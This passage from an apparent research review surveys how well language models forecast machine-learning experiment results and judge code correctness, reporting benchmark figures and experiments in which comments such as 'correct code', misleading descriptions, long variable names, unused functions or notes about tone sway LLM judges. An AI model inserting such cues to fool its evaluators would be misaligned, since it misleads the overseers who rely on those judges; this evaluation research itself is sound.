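The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 names only the winner. Wen and colleagues also tried training GPT-4.1 to reason before answering. They had it write several explanations for each training pair, discarded those that led to the wrong answer and trained it on the rest. This method has worked well in mathematics, but here the resulting models scored 48.0% and 47.8%, below the untuned model.

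The team suspects that the explanations were poor because GPT-4.1 was so close to guessing. Having only two possible answers also makes bad explanations harder to filter out. A faulty mathematical derivation seldom ends in the right number, so checking the answer removes most bad reasoning. But when a model chooses between two ideas, about half of all worthless explanations end in the right choice and pass the check. Training on them teaches the model to write confident arguments that have nothing to do with the result.

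Mule and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on explanations from a stronger model, GPT-5, keeping only those that had led to the right answer. Qwen3-8B then scored just 25.5%, compared with 37.5% when trained on a small set of explanations taken from the original papers. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to about 69% and 71%.

But better forecasts didn't always come with better reasons. One model reached 72.7% through reinforcement learning alone, but during training it stopped writing out its reasoning. Another justified some choices by calling an idea "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. A user learns little from such an explanation about why the idea should work.

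### How well do current models do without special training?

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested how well five LLMs newer than GPT-4.1 could predict results on small machine-learning tasks from past competitions on the website Kaggle. Three LLMs proposed 288 changes to working programs and carried them out. Half of the prompts asked for an improvement and half for a plausible change that would make the result worse. The five forecasters saw the task, the program and its score, the idea, and the resulting changes to the code, and predicted the new score. The team could use 269 of the ideas.

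R² in the table is the share of variation that predictions and results have in common. It ranges from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect straight line).

| Model | R² | Predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

Under a simple statistical model, running the idea that Claude Opus 5.5 ranks highest would yield about 70% of the gain from running the best idea. But Claude's accuracy varied greatly by task, with an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. For the dog task, GPT-6 Astra proposed a much stronger penalty on complexity as a change that should hurt performance. Claude Opus 5.5 also predicted a large drop, but the score improved by one standard deviation.

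These results may overstate the models' forecasting ability. Some ideas were included because an LLM predicted they would fail, so another LLM may easily predict the same. The competitions are also public, so the models' training data may include which tricks worked.

Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimates large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But a sensible forecaster should do this, because an extreme result usually owes something to causes that nobody could foresee. Somebody deciding what to run needs to know the reverse, which is how large the real change tends to be for a given prediction. The published figures give the answer:

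real change per unit of predicted change = R² / slope = 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.8,

where the slope is the average rise in the prediction for each unit of real change. A predicted gain of one standard deviation therefore corresponds to a real gain of about 0.8. The same calculation gives between 0.6 and 0.75 for the other four models. Seen this way, the predictions are too bold.

### Is the weakness in the text or in the judge?

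If fine-tuning makes a model judge the same descriptions more accurately, by more than greater consistency can explain, the descriptions must have contained clues that the model did not use before. *MLE-World* (2026) supports this with a model trained on records of past machine-learning runs. It predicted outcomes more accurately than two much larger LLMs without such training. It was also more accurate than copying the result of the most similar program in the records.

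Even an untuned model can sometimes forecast results from a description. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to forecast training runs from their settings, their code and the first 20% of their results. In a small pilot, some runs differed by a code change that took effect only after that point, so the early results could not distinguish them. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked all 36 pairs correctly. Across the main collection of 682 runs, however, no method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

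How well a program works depends partly on the data, which the code doesn't describe. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to pick the better program in 18,438 pairs of machine-learning programs. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the judge was given only the task and the code, accuracy was 56.7%. Adding a written report on the data raised it to 61.3%, while adding a report on the wrong data made almost no difference.

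Small experiments help much more than reports. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested judges on 1,000 pairs of candidate solutions from an automated research system, leaving out near-ties. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the more promising solution between 64.7% and 67.4% of the time by reading the plans, the code and the results of earlier attempts. Combining the three raised this to 69.4%. The team then let GPT-5 run cut-down versions of the experiments before choosing:

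| Time for small experiments | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (best single model) | 67.4% |
| 5 minutes | 78.5% |
| 30 minutes | 82.8% |
| 4 hours | 84.0% |

Running an idea for five minutes improved the forecast more than combining three leading models did, so the untuned judge could clearly make good use of evidence. Fine-tuning might recover part of that gain from the text alone, but Foster and colleagues didn't test this.

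Even a perfect judge with a complete description would make some error, because the same experiment can give different results each time. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, estimated this variation by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. They also had LLMs predict the scores of 1,173 experiments on private research tasks, after seeing the earlier scores from the same project. On their scale, using the last score as the prediction gives an error of 0.608, and chance variation alone accounts for at least 0.211. The best models' error was about halfway between these two values.

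Running both programs in full does not always identify the better one either. Zheng and colleagues ran both programs in each pair and chose the one with the better score on data held back from training. The chosen program did better on the competition's own test data only 72.2% of the time.

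## How often does a language-model judge pick the program that works?

Code should be easier to judge than research methods, because a programming-contest problem states what the program must do, and each program either passes the tests or fails. The results of a research method depend on data and settings that a description may leave out. LLM judges do better on code, but in a large 2025 test even the best one chose the broken program 18% of the time.

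### How CodeJudgeBench works

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started from 1,055 contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. Seven LLMs, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote several programs for each problem. The team labelled a program good if it passed all of the problem's unit tests and bad if it failed any, then randomly drew one of each to make a pair. When a model's programs for a problem all passed or all failed, the team dropped the problem, so the bad programs come from models that also solved the same problem.

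This produced 2,103 pairs of programs. Another 2,409 pairs contain two attempts to repair a broken program, and the judge also sees the broken program and its error message. The last 840 pairs contain two unit tests, one of which expects the wrong output. The total is 5,352 pairs.

The team tested 26 judges, none of which could run the code. The general-purpose LLMs had to write their own solution first, then compare both candidates with it and choose one. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, and its score is the average of the two. A judge that guesses scores 50%, and so does one that always picks the first program. The forecasting tests in the previous section were stricter because they gave credit for a pair only if the model was right in both orders.

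| Judge | Programs | Repairs | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Self-Taught 70B | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% |

The first three models in the table reason at length before they answer, and the last two don't. This difference mattered more than size or special training. Self-Taught 70B is about nine times as large as Qwen3-8B, and its developers trained it specifically to judge, but it did little better than guessing.

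Unit tests were the hardest to judge for most models. A judge comparing two programs can look for a faulty line, but a unit test contains only an input and an expected output, so the judge has to work out the correct output itself.

### Why the "hard" pairs have such low scores

Jiang and colleagues also sorted the pairs by difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right program in 98.9% of easy pairs, 90.0% of medium pairs and 62.2% of hard ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.9% on the hard pairs, which is worse than guessing.

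These scores are low partly because the team defined difficulty by how many of the strongest judges got a pair right. Suppose five judges each guess at random on every pair, and a pair counts as hard if at most two of them guess right. The judges will average 31% on the hard pairs and 69% on the rest, even though no pair is harder than any other.

A judge that makes different mistakes can do better on the hard pairs than on the easy ones. AceCodeRM-7B, a small model that outputs a score without reasoning first, was right on 37.4% of the easy repair pairs and 51.3% of the hard ones.

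The definition probably explains only part of the difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall score was too low for it to have been one of the strong judges that set the labels, and it still did worse than guessing on the hard pairs. Some broken programs apparently look better than the working ones to many different judges, so a majority vote among judges wouldn't help with those pairs.

### Changing the order or scoring one program at a time

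Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour the second program, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected by order. A shift of 14 points means the judge was right in only one of the two orders for at least 14% of pairs. The share can be much higher, since changes in opposite directions cancel out.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found the same weakness in GPT-5. The model agreed with developers' choices 53% to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of task, and scored 41% to 54% on a measure that also requires the judge to be consistent when the order of the options changes. Developers can prefer code that doesn't work, so these figures don't measure correctness.

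Pointwise judging avoids the problem of order, but it creates another. When Jiang and colleagues had ten of the judges score each program alone from 1 to 5, the good and bad programs got the same score in about half of the pairs. These are three of the ten:

| Judge | Good program scored higher | Bad program scored higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46.1% | 7.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5% | 7.6% | 46.9% |
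| DeepCoder-14B | 27.1% | 16.6% | 56.3% |

When QwQ-32B gave the two programs different scores, it was right 86% of the time. With ties broken at random, its accuracy would be about 69%, compared with 76.9% for pairwise judging. Seeing both programs helps, but less than one might expect from the number of ties. A five-point scale also makes ties likely, whereas a verifier that uses the probability of "yes" as its score, like the one from Shum and colleagues, would rarely produce an exact tie.

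### Finding a working program among five

The team also tested how well the judges would do at best-of-N selection. A model wrote five programs for each problem, and each judge compared a correct program with every incorrect one. The judge got credit only if it chose the correct program every time.

| Judge | Programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.3% | 73.5% |
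| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.5% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.2% | 65.2% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 29.9% | 61.1% |

Small error rates add up in this test. If a judge is right in 80% of comparisons and its errors are independent, a correct program will beat four incorrect ones only

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41%

of the time. Inconsistent judges suffer most. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy on single pairs of programs, but AceReason did worse here. Jiang and colleagues blame its sensitivity to order.

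A score of 42.5% doesn't mean a user would get a working program 42.5% of the time. For most problems, four of the five programs were correct, and any of the four would have satisfied the user. A random pick from Gemini 2.5 Pro's five programs would work 61% to 65% of the time. The test is useful for comparing judges, but it doesn't show how much better a judge does than a random pick.

### Is this one program correct?

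In CodeJudgeBench, one of the two candidates always works. A developer with a single program can't assume that it works, and needs a judge to say whether it does. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested judges on this task.

The study used CoderEval, a collection of 230 Java and 230 Python tasks. Each task has a written description, a function written by a human programmer and a set of tests. Eight LLMs wrote functions for the tasks, and then the same eight judged all the functions, including the human ones. The judges saw the description and one function at a time, without a reference solution. Each judge was given 2,686 functions to assess.

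The best judge was GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old when the study appeared. These are its error rates:

| Error | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance (wrong functions called right) | 50% | 35% |
| False rejection (right functions called wrong) | 28% | 54% |

A coin toss would make each error 50% of the time. GPT-4-turbo's two error rates average 39% for Java and 44.5% for Python, so it was only a little better than chance at telling which functions worked. The smallest models were no better than chance.

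The judges' correct answers weren't all luck either. The team took 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly accepted and inserted a bug into each. Each model rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. But when the team rewrote the original functions without changing what they did, GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. The models may therefore have rejected some of the buggy versions because the code had changed, rather than because it had a bug.

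### When the tests were wrong

Before the experiment, Crupi and colleagues checked CoderEval's tests and removed 86 of the 460 tasks because their tests were unreliable. In 59 of these tasks, the human programmer's own solution failed. In another nine, an empty function passed, and in the remaining 18, a function that only returned a fixed value such as 0 or "null" passed.

Faults like these make correct judgements look like errors. If an empty function passes its tests, the comparison with the tests counts a judge's correct rejection as a false rejection. It also counts a correct acceptance as a false acceptance when a correct solution fails a test.

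The cleaning missed some faulty functions. The team read a sample of 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections for each judge to find out why the judges had erred. A few of the "false rejections" were of faulty functions that had passed weak tests.

In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge simply missed an error, such as a function not checking for empty values when the description required it. In 32%, the judge lacked information about other code that the function needed to use. Another 27% came from ambiguous descriptions, where the function did something the description allowed but the tests did not. Crupi and colleagues don't really consider these last cases failures of the judge.

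In a third of false rejections, the judge criticised statements that weren't in the function or reported something as missing when it was there. In 19%, it misunderstood a statement.

### Did the judges underrate human programmers?

Crupi and colleagues report that all eight judges underrated code written by people and overrated code written by LLMs. Their measure is

bias = share of functions the judge accepts − share that pass the tests,

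so a positive number means that the judge is too generous. For Java, GPT-4-turbo's bias was between +0.19 and +0.41 for functions by the various LLMs and −0.47 for functions by people.

Much of this contrast follows from how the team chose the tasks. It removed every task whose human solution failed, so all the remaining human functions pass. The bias for these functions can't be above zero, because no judge can accept more than 100% of them. LLM functions often fail, so their bias can be positive. With GPT-4-turbo's overall error rates for Java, the bias would be −0.28 for any set of functions that all pass and +0.50 for any set that all fail, whether humans or LLMs wrote them.

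But the gap between −0.47 and −0.28 still needs explaining. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human functions. It rejected 28% of all the correct Java functions, including the human ones, so it must have rejected less than 28% of the correct LLM functions. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to an LLM. The human functions may also be for harder tasks on average, because they include a solution to every task, while the correct LLM functions come only from tasks that an LLM solved. A fair test would compare correct human and LLM functions for the same task.

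### How far do these figures hold for 2026 models?

The exact percentages are out of date. The conference version of *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still reports on 26 judges, and it also reports that renamed variables and misleading comments can change a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a current model would probably score above 82% on the same pairs, but nobody appears to have published such a score.

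A higher score on old pairs wouldn't show that judging has become easier, because the code has changed too. Even within CodeJudgeBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 90% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 70% of pairs it had written itself. Its own pairs may be harder because a stronger programmer's mistakes are subtler, or because the problems it sometimes fails on are more difficult.

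Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, separated these two explanations by comparing patches for the same problems. Three LLM judges read patches from 35 coding systems for 250 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source projects. The judges were more likely to accept a failed patch when a stronger system had written it. Li repeated the analysis with eight versions of another coding system on the same issues. Ranking those versions by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by how often the judges accepted their failed patches, with an average correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean identical rankings).

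This can mislead a team that uses a judge to decide whether a new version of its system is better. The new version may fail as often as the old one but in ways that the judge misses. Li compared 20 pairs of versions using three judges each, for a total of 60 comparisons. In eight of them, the judge's verdicts indicated a clear improvement but the test results did not.

### Newer judges reject more working code

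Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five LLMs more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty version. The judges saw one version at a time and could not run it. The newest judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The table shows its errors on three collections of tasks, first when it gave only a verdict and then when it also had to explain and fix any fault.

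| Collection | False acceptance, verdict only | False rejection, verdict only | False acceptance, with fix | False rejection, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.6% | 36.0% |
| MBPP | 6.6% | 58.5% | 5.4% | 62.3% |
| QuixBugs | 5.0% | 40.0% | 2.5% | 50.0% |

Claude rarely accepted a faulty program, but it rejected between a quarter and three-fifths of the correct ones. If 80% of a team's programs worked and Claude made errors at the same rates as on MBPP when it gave only a verdict, 71% of the programs it rejected would be correct.

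Asking for a fix made some judges far stricter. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on MBPP rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation and the fix, so the increase came from the request itself, not from the judge writing out objections first.

Across all five models, nearly half of the explanations for false rejections were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14% were claims that the program didn't meet a requirement that wasn't actually in the task.

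The meaning of a score also depends on what the judge was asked to rate. In *DevBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 43.5% of tasks, more than any other model, but an LLM judge scored it lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro (6.11 against 7.71). The judge was rating relevance and helpfulness, so these scores are not evidence that it misjudged correctness.

### Patches for whole projects

A language model can judge code in large projects quite accurately without running it, if it has enough to read. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 judged patches for SWE-bench Verified issues by reading alone. It was right 87.5% of the time in a single response and 93.0% of the time when it worked through the project in about 38 steps. However, it could read the tests and a patch known to be correct, so it had to predict the results of tests it could see, which is easier than deciding what a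 correct patch should do.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave newer models a harder job. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites, without seeing a correct patch or the tests behind the labels. All 90 patches had passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard, based mainly on stronger tests. The reviewers were allowed to run code, so this was not an execution-free evaluation. Each model worked at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much it does before answering. These are the shares of wrong patches that the models accepted at the lowest and highest levels:

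| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong patches and rejected only 9% of the correct ones. In Jin and Chen's study, the judges mostly made the opposite error, rejecting correct code.

The code being judged probably explains much of the difference. Jin and Chen's faulty programs were short functions with known bugs, whereas the Django patches had already passed one set of tests, which would have removed most of the obvious mistakes. Shen and colleagues also told their reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a defect that mattered. An error rate measured on one kind of code is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on another.

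The tests in this study may also be unreliable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not require the behaviour that the stronger test checks, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Without those 32, the study no longer shows that more effort reduces false acceptance. The team also rechecked all 90 labels after collecting the reviews and changed 11 of them. In seven cases, a patch had failed only because it differed from the official fix in a detail that wasn't in the issue, such as the wording of a message.

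## Which features of code sway a judge without changing what the code does?

An LLM judge can misjudge a program because the bug is hard to find, or because an irrelevant feature, such as a confident comment, changed its verdict. To isolate the effect of irrelevant features, researchers take a program they know is right or wrong, change its appearance but not its behaviour, and ask the judge again. Any change in the verdict beyond random variation must come from the change in appearance.

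### Six edits

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran this test in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language, they took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests, each with one correct and one incorrect human solution. The incorrect programs all ran but gave wrong answers. The team deleted every comment to get a plain baseline, then made six separate edits.

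Four of the edits add comments. One adds the words "correct code", one attributes the program to an expert, one attributes it to a beginner, and one adds two or three lines that misdescribe what the program does. The remaining edits either replace each variable name with 24 random letters or add a function that the program never uses.

The judges saw the task and one program, reasoned step by step, and said whether the program was correct. These are the results for two of them on Java:

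| Edit | GPT-4o: correct programs accepted | GPT-4o: wrong programs rejected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct programs accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 63.3% | 61.7% | 84.8% |
| "Correct code" | 91.8% | 51.0% | 79.3% | 65.5% |
| Expert author | 87.0% | 59.0% | 63.0% | 84.5% |
| Beginner author | 80.1% | 67.3% | 52.2% | 88.5% |
| Task misdescribed | 59.8% | 78.5% | 43.2% | 86.3% |
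| Random names | 84.8% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Unused function | 81.5% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 78.5% |

The comment "correct code" lowered Claude's detection rate for wrong programs from 84.8% to 65.5%, so Claude missed about 39 more of the 200 wrong programs. Comments that misdescribed the task lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct programs from 86.5% to 59.8%.

Each figure comes from only 200 programs, so a change of two or three points could be chance. Claiming that an expert wrote the code therefore had no clear effect on these two judges. The beginner comment had a modest effect, but it made judges harsher in 95% of the comparisons across all languages and models, which is hard to attribute to chance. Adding a single unused function did not make judges consistently harsher or more lenient.

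Comments that misdescribed the code shifted the larger model's accuracy more in both model families. The average shift was 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. For Meta's Llama 3.1, it was 19.1 points for the large version and 11.7 for the small one. These models are old by now, so the effects may differ in size for current judges.

### More lenient or less accurate?

An edit can make a judge more likely to accept any program, or it can make the judge worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. Averaging the judge's accuracy on correct programs with its accuracy on incorrect programs helps separate these effects.

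The comment "correct code" mostly made Claude more lenient. Claude accepted 17.6 percentage points more of the correct programs and 19.3 points more of the wrong ones, while its average accuracy only fell from about 73% to 72%. Its acceptances still became less reliable. If half of all programs are correct, 80% of those Claude accepts without the comment are correct, compared with only 70% of those it accepts with the comment. The comment could also distort a choice between programs if only some of them carry it.

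The misdescribing comments lowered accuracy more. Claude's average fell to about 65%, because it rejected many more correct programs and caught hardly any more wrong ones. GPT-4o's average fell from 75% to 69%. A comment that misdescribes the task is some reason for suspicion, since the programmer may have misunderstood the task, but the judges had both the task and the code and could have checked one against the other.

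### Longer names and unused functions

Moon and colleagues studied the two edits that don't involve comments more closely, using Python programs and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. They replaced the variable names with random strings of 1 to 48 letters. One-letter names made Gemini harsher, but longer names made it more lenient, and this effect grew with length. With 24-letter names, it accepted 84.3% of correct programs, up from 79.7%, and rejected 51.8% of wrong ones, down from 63.5%.

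The team suggests that an LLM may treat long names as a sign of sophistication. Random names also make code harder to follow, so Gemini may have missed more bugs. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Adding more unused functions had a larger effect:

| Unused functions | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 63.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 60.3% |
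| 4 | 85.0% | 49.8% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 44.9% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 46.7% |

Gemini accepted more than half of the wrong programs when they contained eight unused functions. The functions also made the correct programs almost six times as long, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of length and apparent complexity. The functions came from correct solutions to other problems, so even the wrong programs contained a lot of sound code.

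### Why didn't writing tests first solve the problem?

Gemini judged programs less accurately when Moon and colleagues asked it to think up test cases before giving its verdict, a step that might have made it pay more attention to what the program does. Its average accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. It became harsher even on the unedited programs, accepting 63.8% of the correct ones instead of 79.7%.

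The edits still changed its verdicts. "Correct code" raised the acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, about as much as before, and lowered the detection of wrong ones by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. The misdescribing comments lowered the acceptance of correct programs by only 3.3 points instead of 10.8.

This pattern makes sense if the judge predicts the test results by reading the code. To write a test, the judge has to work out the correct output from the task, which makes a false description in the comments less persuasive. But unless the tests are run, the judge also has to predict what the program would output, and a comment that calls the code correct can influence that prediction.

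### Notes about the code

Judges often see information that isn't part of the code, such as which model wrote it or whether it has been revised. *Bias in the Loop* tests how such information affects three judges, using the 5,352 pairs from CodeJudgeBench. The team added a note about each candidate without changing the code. One of the eleven notes said that the first candidate "communicates in a confident, constructive tone" and that the second was hesitant and somewhat negative.

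The table shows how four of the notes affected Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, when it chose between two programs. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of all choices that went to the first program.

| Note about the first program | Accuracy when the first program is right | Accuracy when the second program is right | Chose the first program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 58% |
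| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 92% |
| Refined version | 86.9% | 16.8% | 85% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% | 77% |
| Long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 29% |

With the note about tone, the judge chose the first program almost every time, whether it worked or not. However, the judge averaged only 52.6% accuracy without any note, so the notes had little judgement to override.

A more capable small model, Qwen3-4B, was harder to sway. With the note about a refined version, it chose the first program 56% of the time, up from 46%, and its average accuracy stayed at about 71%. But it gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of its inputs, so its scores may leave out many of the harder pairs.

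To save money, the team tested its third judge, an OpenAI GPT model, only with the right answer listed first. The note about tone raised its accuracy on pairs of programs from 80.0% to 88.9%. This gain doesn't show better judgement, because the same note might have helped a wrong program just as much. Most of the gain came from the hard pairs, where accuracy rose from 60.2% to 70.5%, while the easy pairs had almost no room for improvement.

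Telling a judge that a program is long apparently has a different effect from showing it more code. All three judges became less likely to choose a program when a note described it as long and detailed, but Gemini became more likely to accept programs lengthened with unused functions.

The team also gave the judges each case twice to see whether they would repeat their verdicts. A judge may do so just because it follows the same irrelevant cue both times. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B made the same choice in 58.6% of the pairs of programs. With the note about tone, it did so in 86.1%, because it nearly always chose the first program. When the GPT judge compared unit tests, a note about attractive formatting and trivia raised its consistency from 69.9% to 81.6% but lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%.

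### Do judges care more about appearance than developers do?

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* examines which qualities of an answer predict whether developers and 13 judges choose it. It covers about 500 pairs of answers in each of three settings: suggestions that complete a line or block of code, answers in a chat, and edits to existing code. Engineers and an LLM listed ways the paired answers differed, such as clarity or error handling. GPT-5.1 then marked which answer in each pair had more of each quality, and the team estimated how strongly each quality predicted the choices.

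In chats, judges gave more weight than developers did to explanations of the code, and less to details specific to the user's problem. This fits the idea that judges reward polished presentation. In code completions, however, judges gave more weight to whether the code's logic fitted the task, and less to whether the code was explicit and clear. They also undervalued clarity in edits.

Both completions in one pair calculate how many days in a row a stock price has been no higher than today's. The developer chose the version that sets the value for the first day explicitly. Five of the eight judges that gave a consistent answer preferred the other, more minimal version.

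These results suggest that a judge's preferences depend on the kind of work it is judging. They don't show that the judges were better than developers at finding working code, because the logic ratings came from GPT-5.1 rather than from tests. A quality can also predict a judge's choice without causing it.

The best judge in each setting agreed with developers 56% to 68% of the time, but these figures exclude pairs where swapping the order of the two answers changed the judge's choice. Atla Selene 1, a model trained specifically as a judge, had the best score in chats, at 67.4%. Its other published score implies that it made the same choice in both orders on only about 36% of the pairs.

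### Judges that are too harsh

Some judges reject correct code more often than they accept wrong code. A simple preference for plausible code over working code doesn't explain this, because it would mainly lead judges to accept wrong code. On the unedited Java programs in Moon and colleagues' study, which contained no misleading comments, GPT-4o accepted 37% of the wrong programs and rejected 14% of the correct ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 15% of the wrong programs and rejected 38% of the correct ones.

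Asking a judge for more than a verdict can also make it harsher. Jin and Chen found this when they asked GPT-4o to explain and fix any fault in short Python programs. On the MBPP collection, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 267 more programs with the longer request, which prevented at most 19 wrong acceptances.

Most of this increase came from asking for an explanation, which raised GPT-4o's false rejection rate from 35.9% to 74.1%. But the same request hardly affected Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it lowered the rate for Mistral Small, an open model, from 60.9% to 47.8%.

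Style was rarely the stated reason when a judge rejected a correct program. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by their main complaint. Besides the unfounded claims of faulty logic and the invented requirements, 13% cited a supposed mistake at a boundary, such as stopping a loop one step early, and 12% misread the task. Complaints about readability, speed and numerical precision made up a small share. The explanations may not reveal what influenced the verdicts, but they suggest that the judges were assessing whether the code worked, and doing so incorrectly.

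Some explanations contradicted the verdict. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to look for these contradictions and found 61 in GPT-4o's own reviews and 147 in Gemini's. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, the model rejected the program but gave an explanation that favoured it. In 88% of Gemini's, the model accepted the program while describing a fault.

A judge can correctly reject a program but misidentify the bug. When GPT-4o correctly rejected faulty programs from the HumanEval collection, its explanations described the visible symptom, such as a wrong output, 98% of the time, but identified the type of bug only 59% of the time.

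Jin and Chen reduced the harshness by running code. When a judge rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both versions passed and behaved the same way, or if only the original passed, they accepted the original. Averaged over the five models, false rejection fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. False acceptance rose slightly in most cases, by at most 2.5 points. However, the method used the benchmark's tests, and many users have no comparable tests for their own code. A developer who does have good tests hardly needs a judge to say whether the code is correct.

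### Why not delete the comments?

Deleting comments before judging would remove the effect of a comment such as "correct code", but not the effect of random names or unused functions. It also wouldn't fix the errors that GPT-4o and Claude made on the unedited programs, because those programs had no comments.

Comments also contain useful information, and Jiang and colleagues found that judges did better on CodeJudgeBench when they saw the comments and reasoning in a model's full response. The tidy program from the first section, which wrongly returns 0 for [-3, -1, -2], shows how a comment can help. Its first line of working code is:

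```python
best = 0       # largest sum found so far
```

At this point the program hasn't found any sums, so 0 can't be the largest one. A careful judge could find the bug by comparing the comment with the code. But the description at the top is false, because the program doesn't always return the largest sum of a non-empty run as described. Deleting all the comments would remove both this false description and the comment that could help a judge find the bug.

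A developer could instead delete only the comments that praise the code or describe its author, which are easy to recognise and don't explain how the code works. That would leave the comments that misdescribe the code, which lowered both judges' average accuracy on Java the most. They look like ordinary comments, and the only way to tell that they are false is to work out what the code does.

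## Why does reading not settle what running would show?

To find out whether a plausible comment is false, a judge has to work out what the code does, and the program's text usually contains enough information for this. A judge can't work out the result of proposed research from the proposal alone, because the result depends on facts that perhaps nobody knows yet.

### Fixed outcomes and unknown ones

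A program's output depends on three things:

output = f(program, input, environment),

where the environment includes the version of the programming language, the libraries and any files the program reads. The computer uses nothing else, so a judge with the same three things has all the information it needs. Anyone with a pencil and some patience can find that the tidy program from the first section returns 0 for [-3, -1, -2]. A judge who gets this wrong has made a mistake in reasoning.

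The result of a research idea depends on more:

result = f(method, details of the experiment, data, model, chance).

A proposal describes the method and some details. One idea in the Stanford study was to make an LLM act as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. Whether this works depends on how particular LLMs respond to particular prompts, which nobody knew before the experiment. A judge could guess the result from similar experiments but couldn't derive it from even a careful reading of the proposal.

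The boundary isn't sharp. Once an executor has fixed the code, data, model and random numbers, the experiment is a program with a fixed result. But working out that result would mean calculating with the billions of numbers in an LLM, which amounts to running the experiment. Judges of code can also lack information. Crupi and colleagues found that judges sometimes rejected a working function because it relied on other code they couldn't see.

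Researchers have proposed several causes for judges' mistakes and tested them mostly on code, where they can compare a verdict with a fixed answer.

### Mistakes in tracing a program

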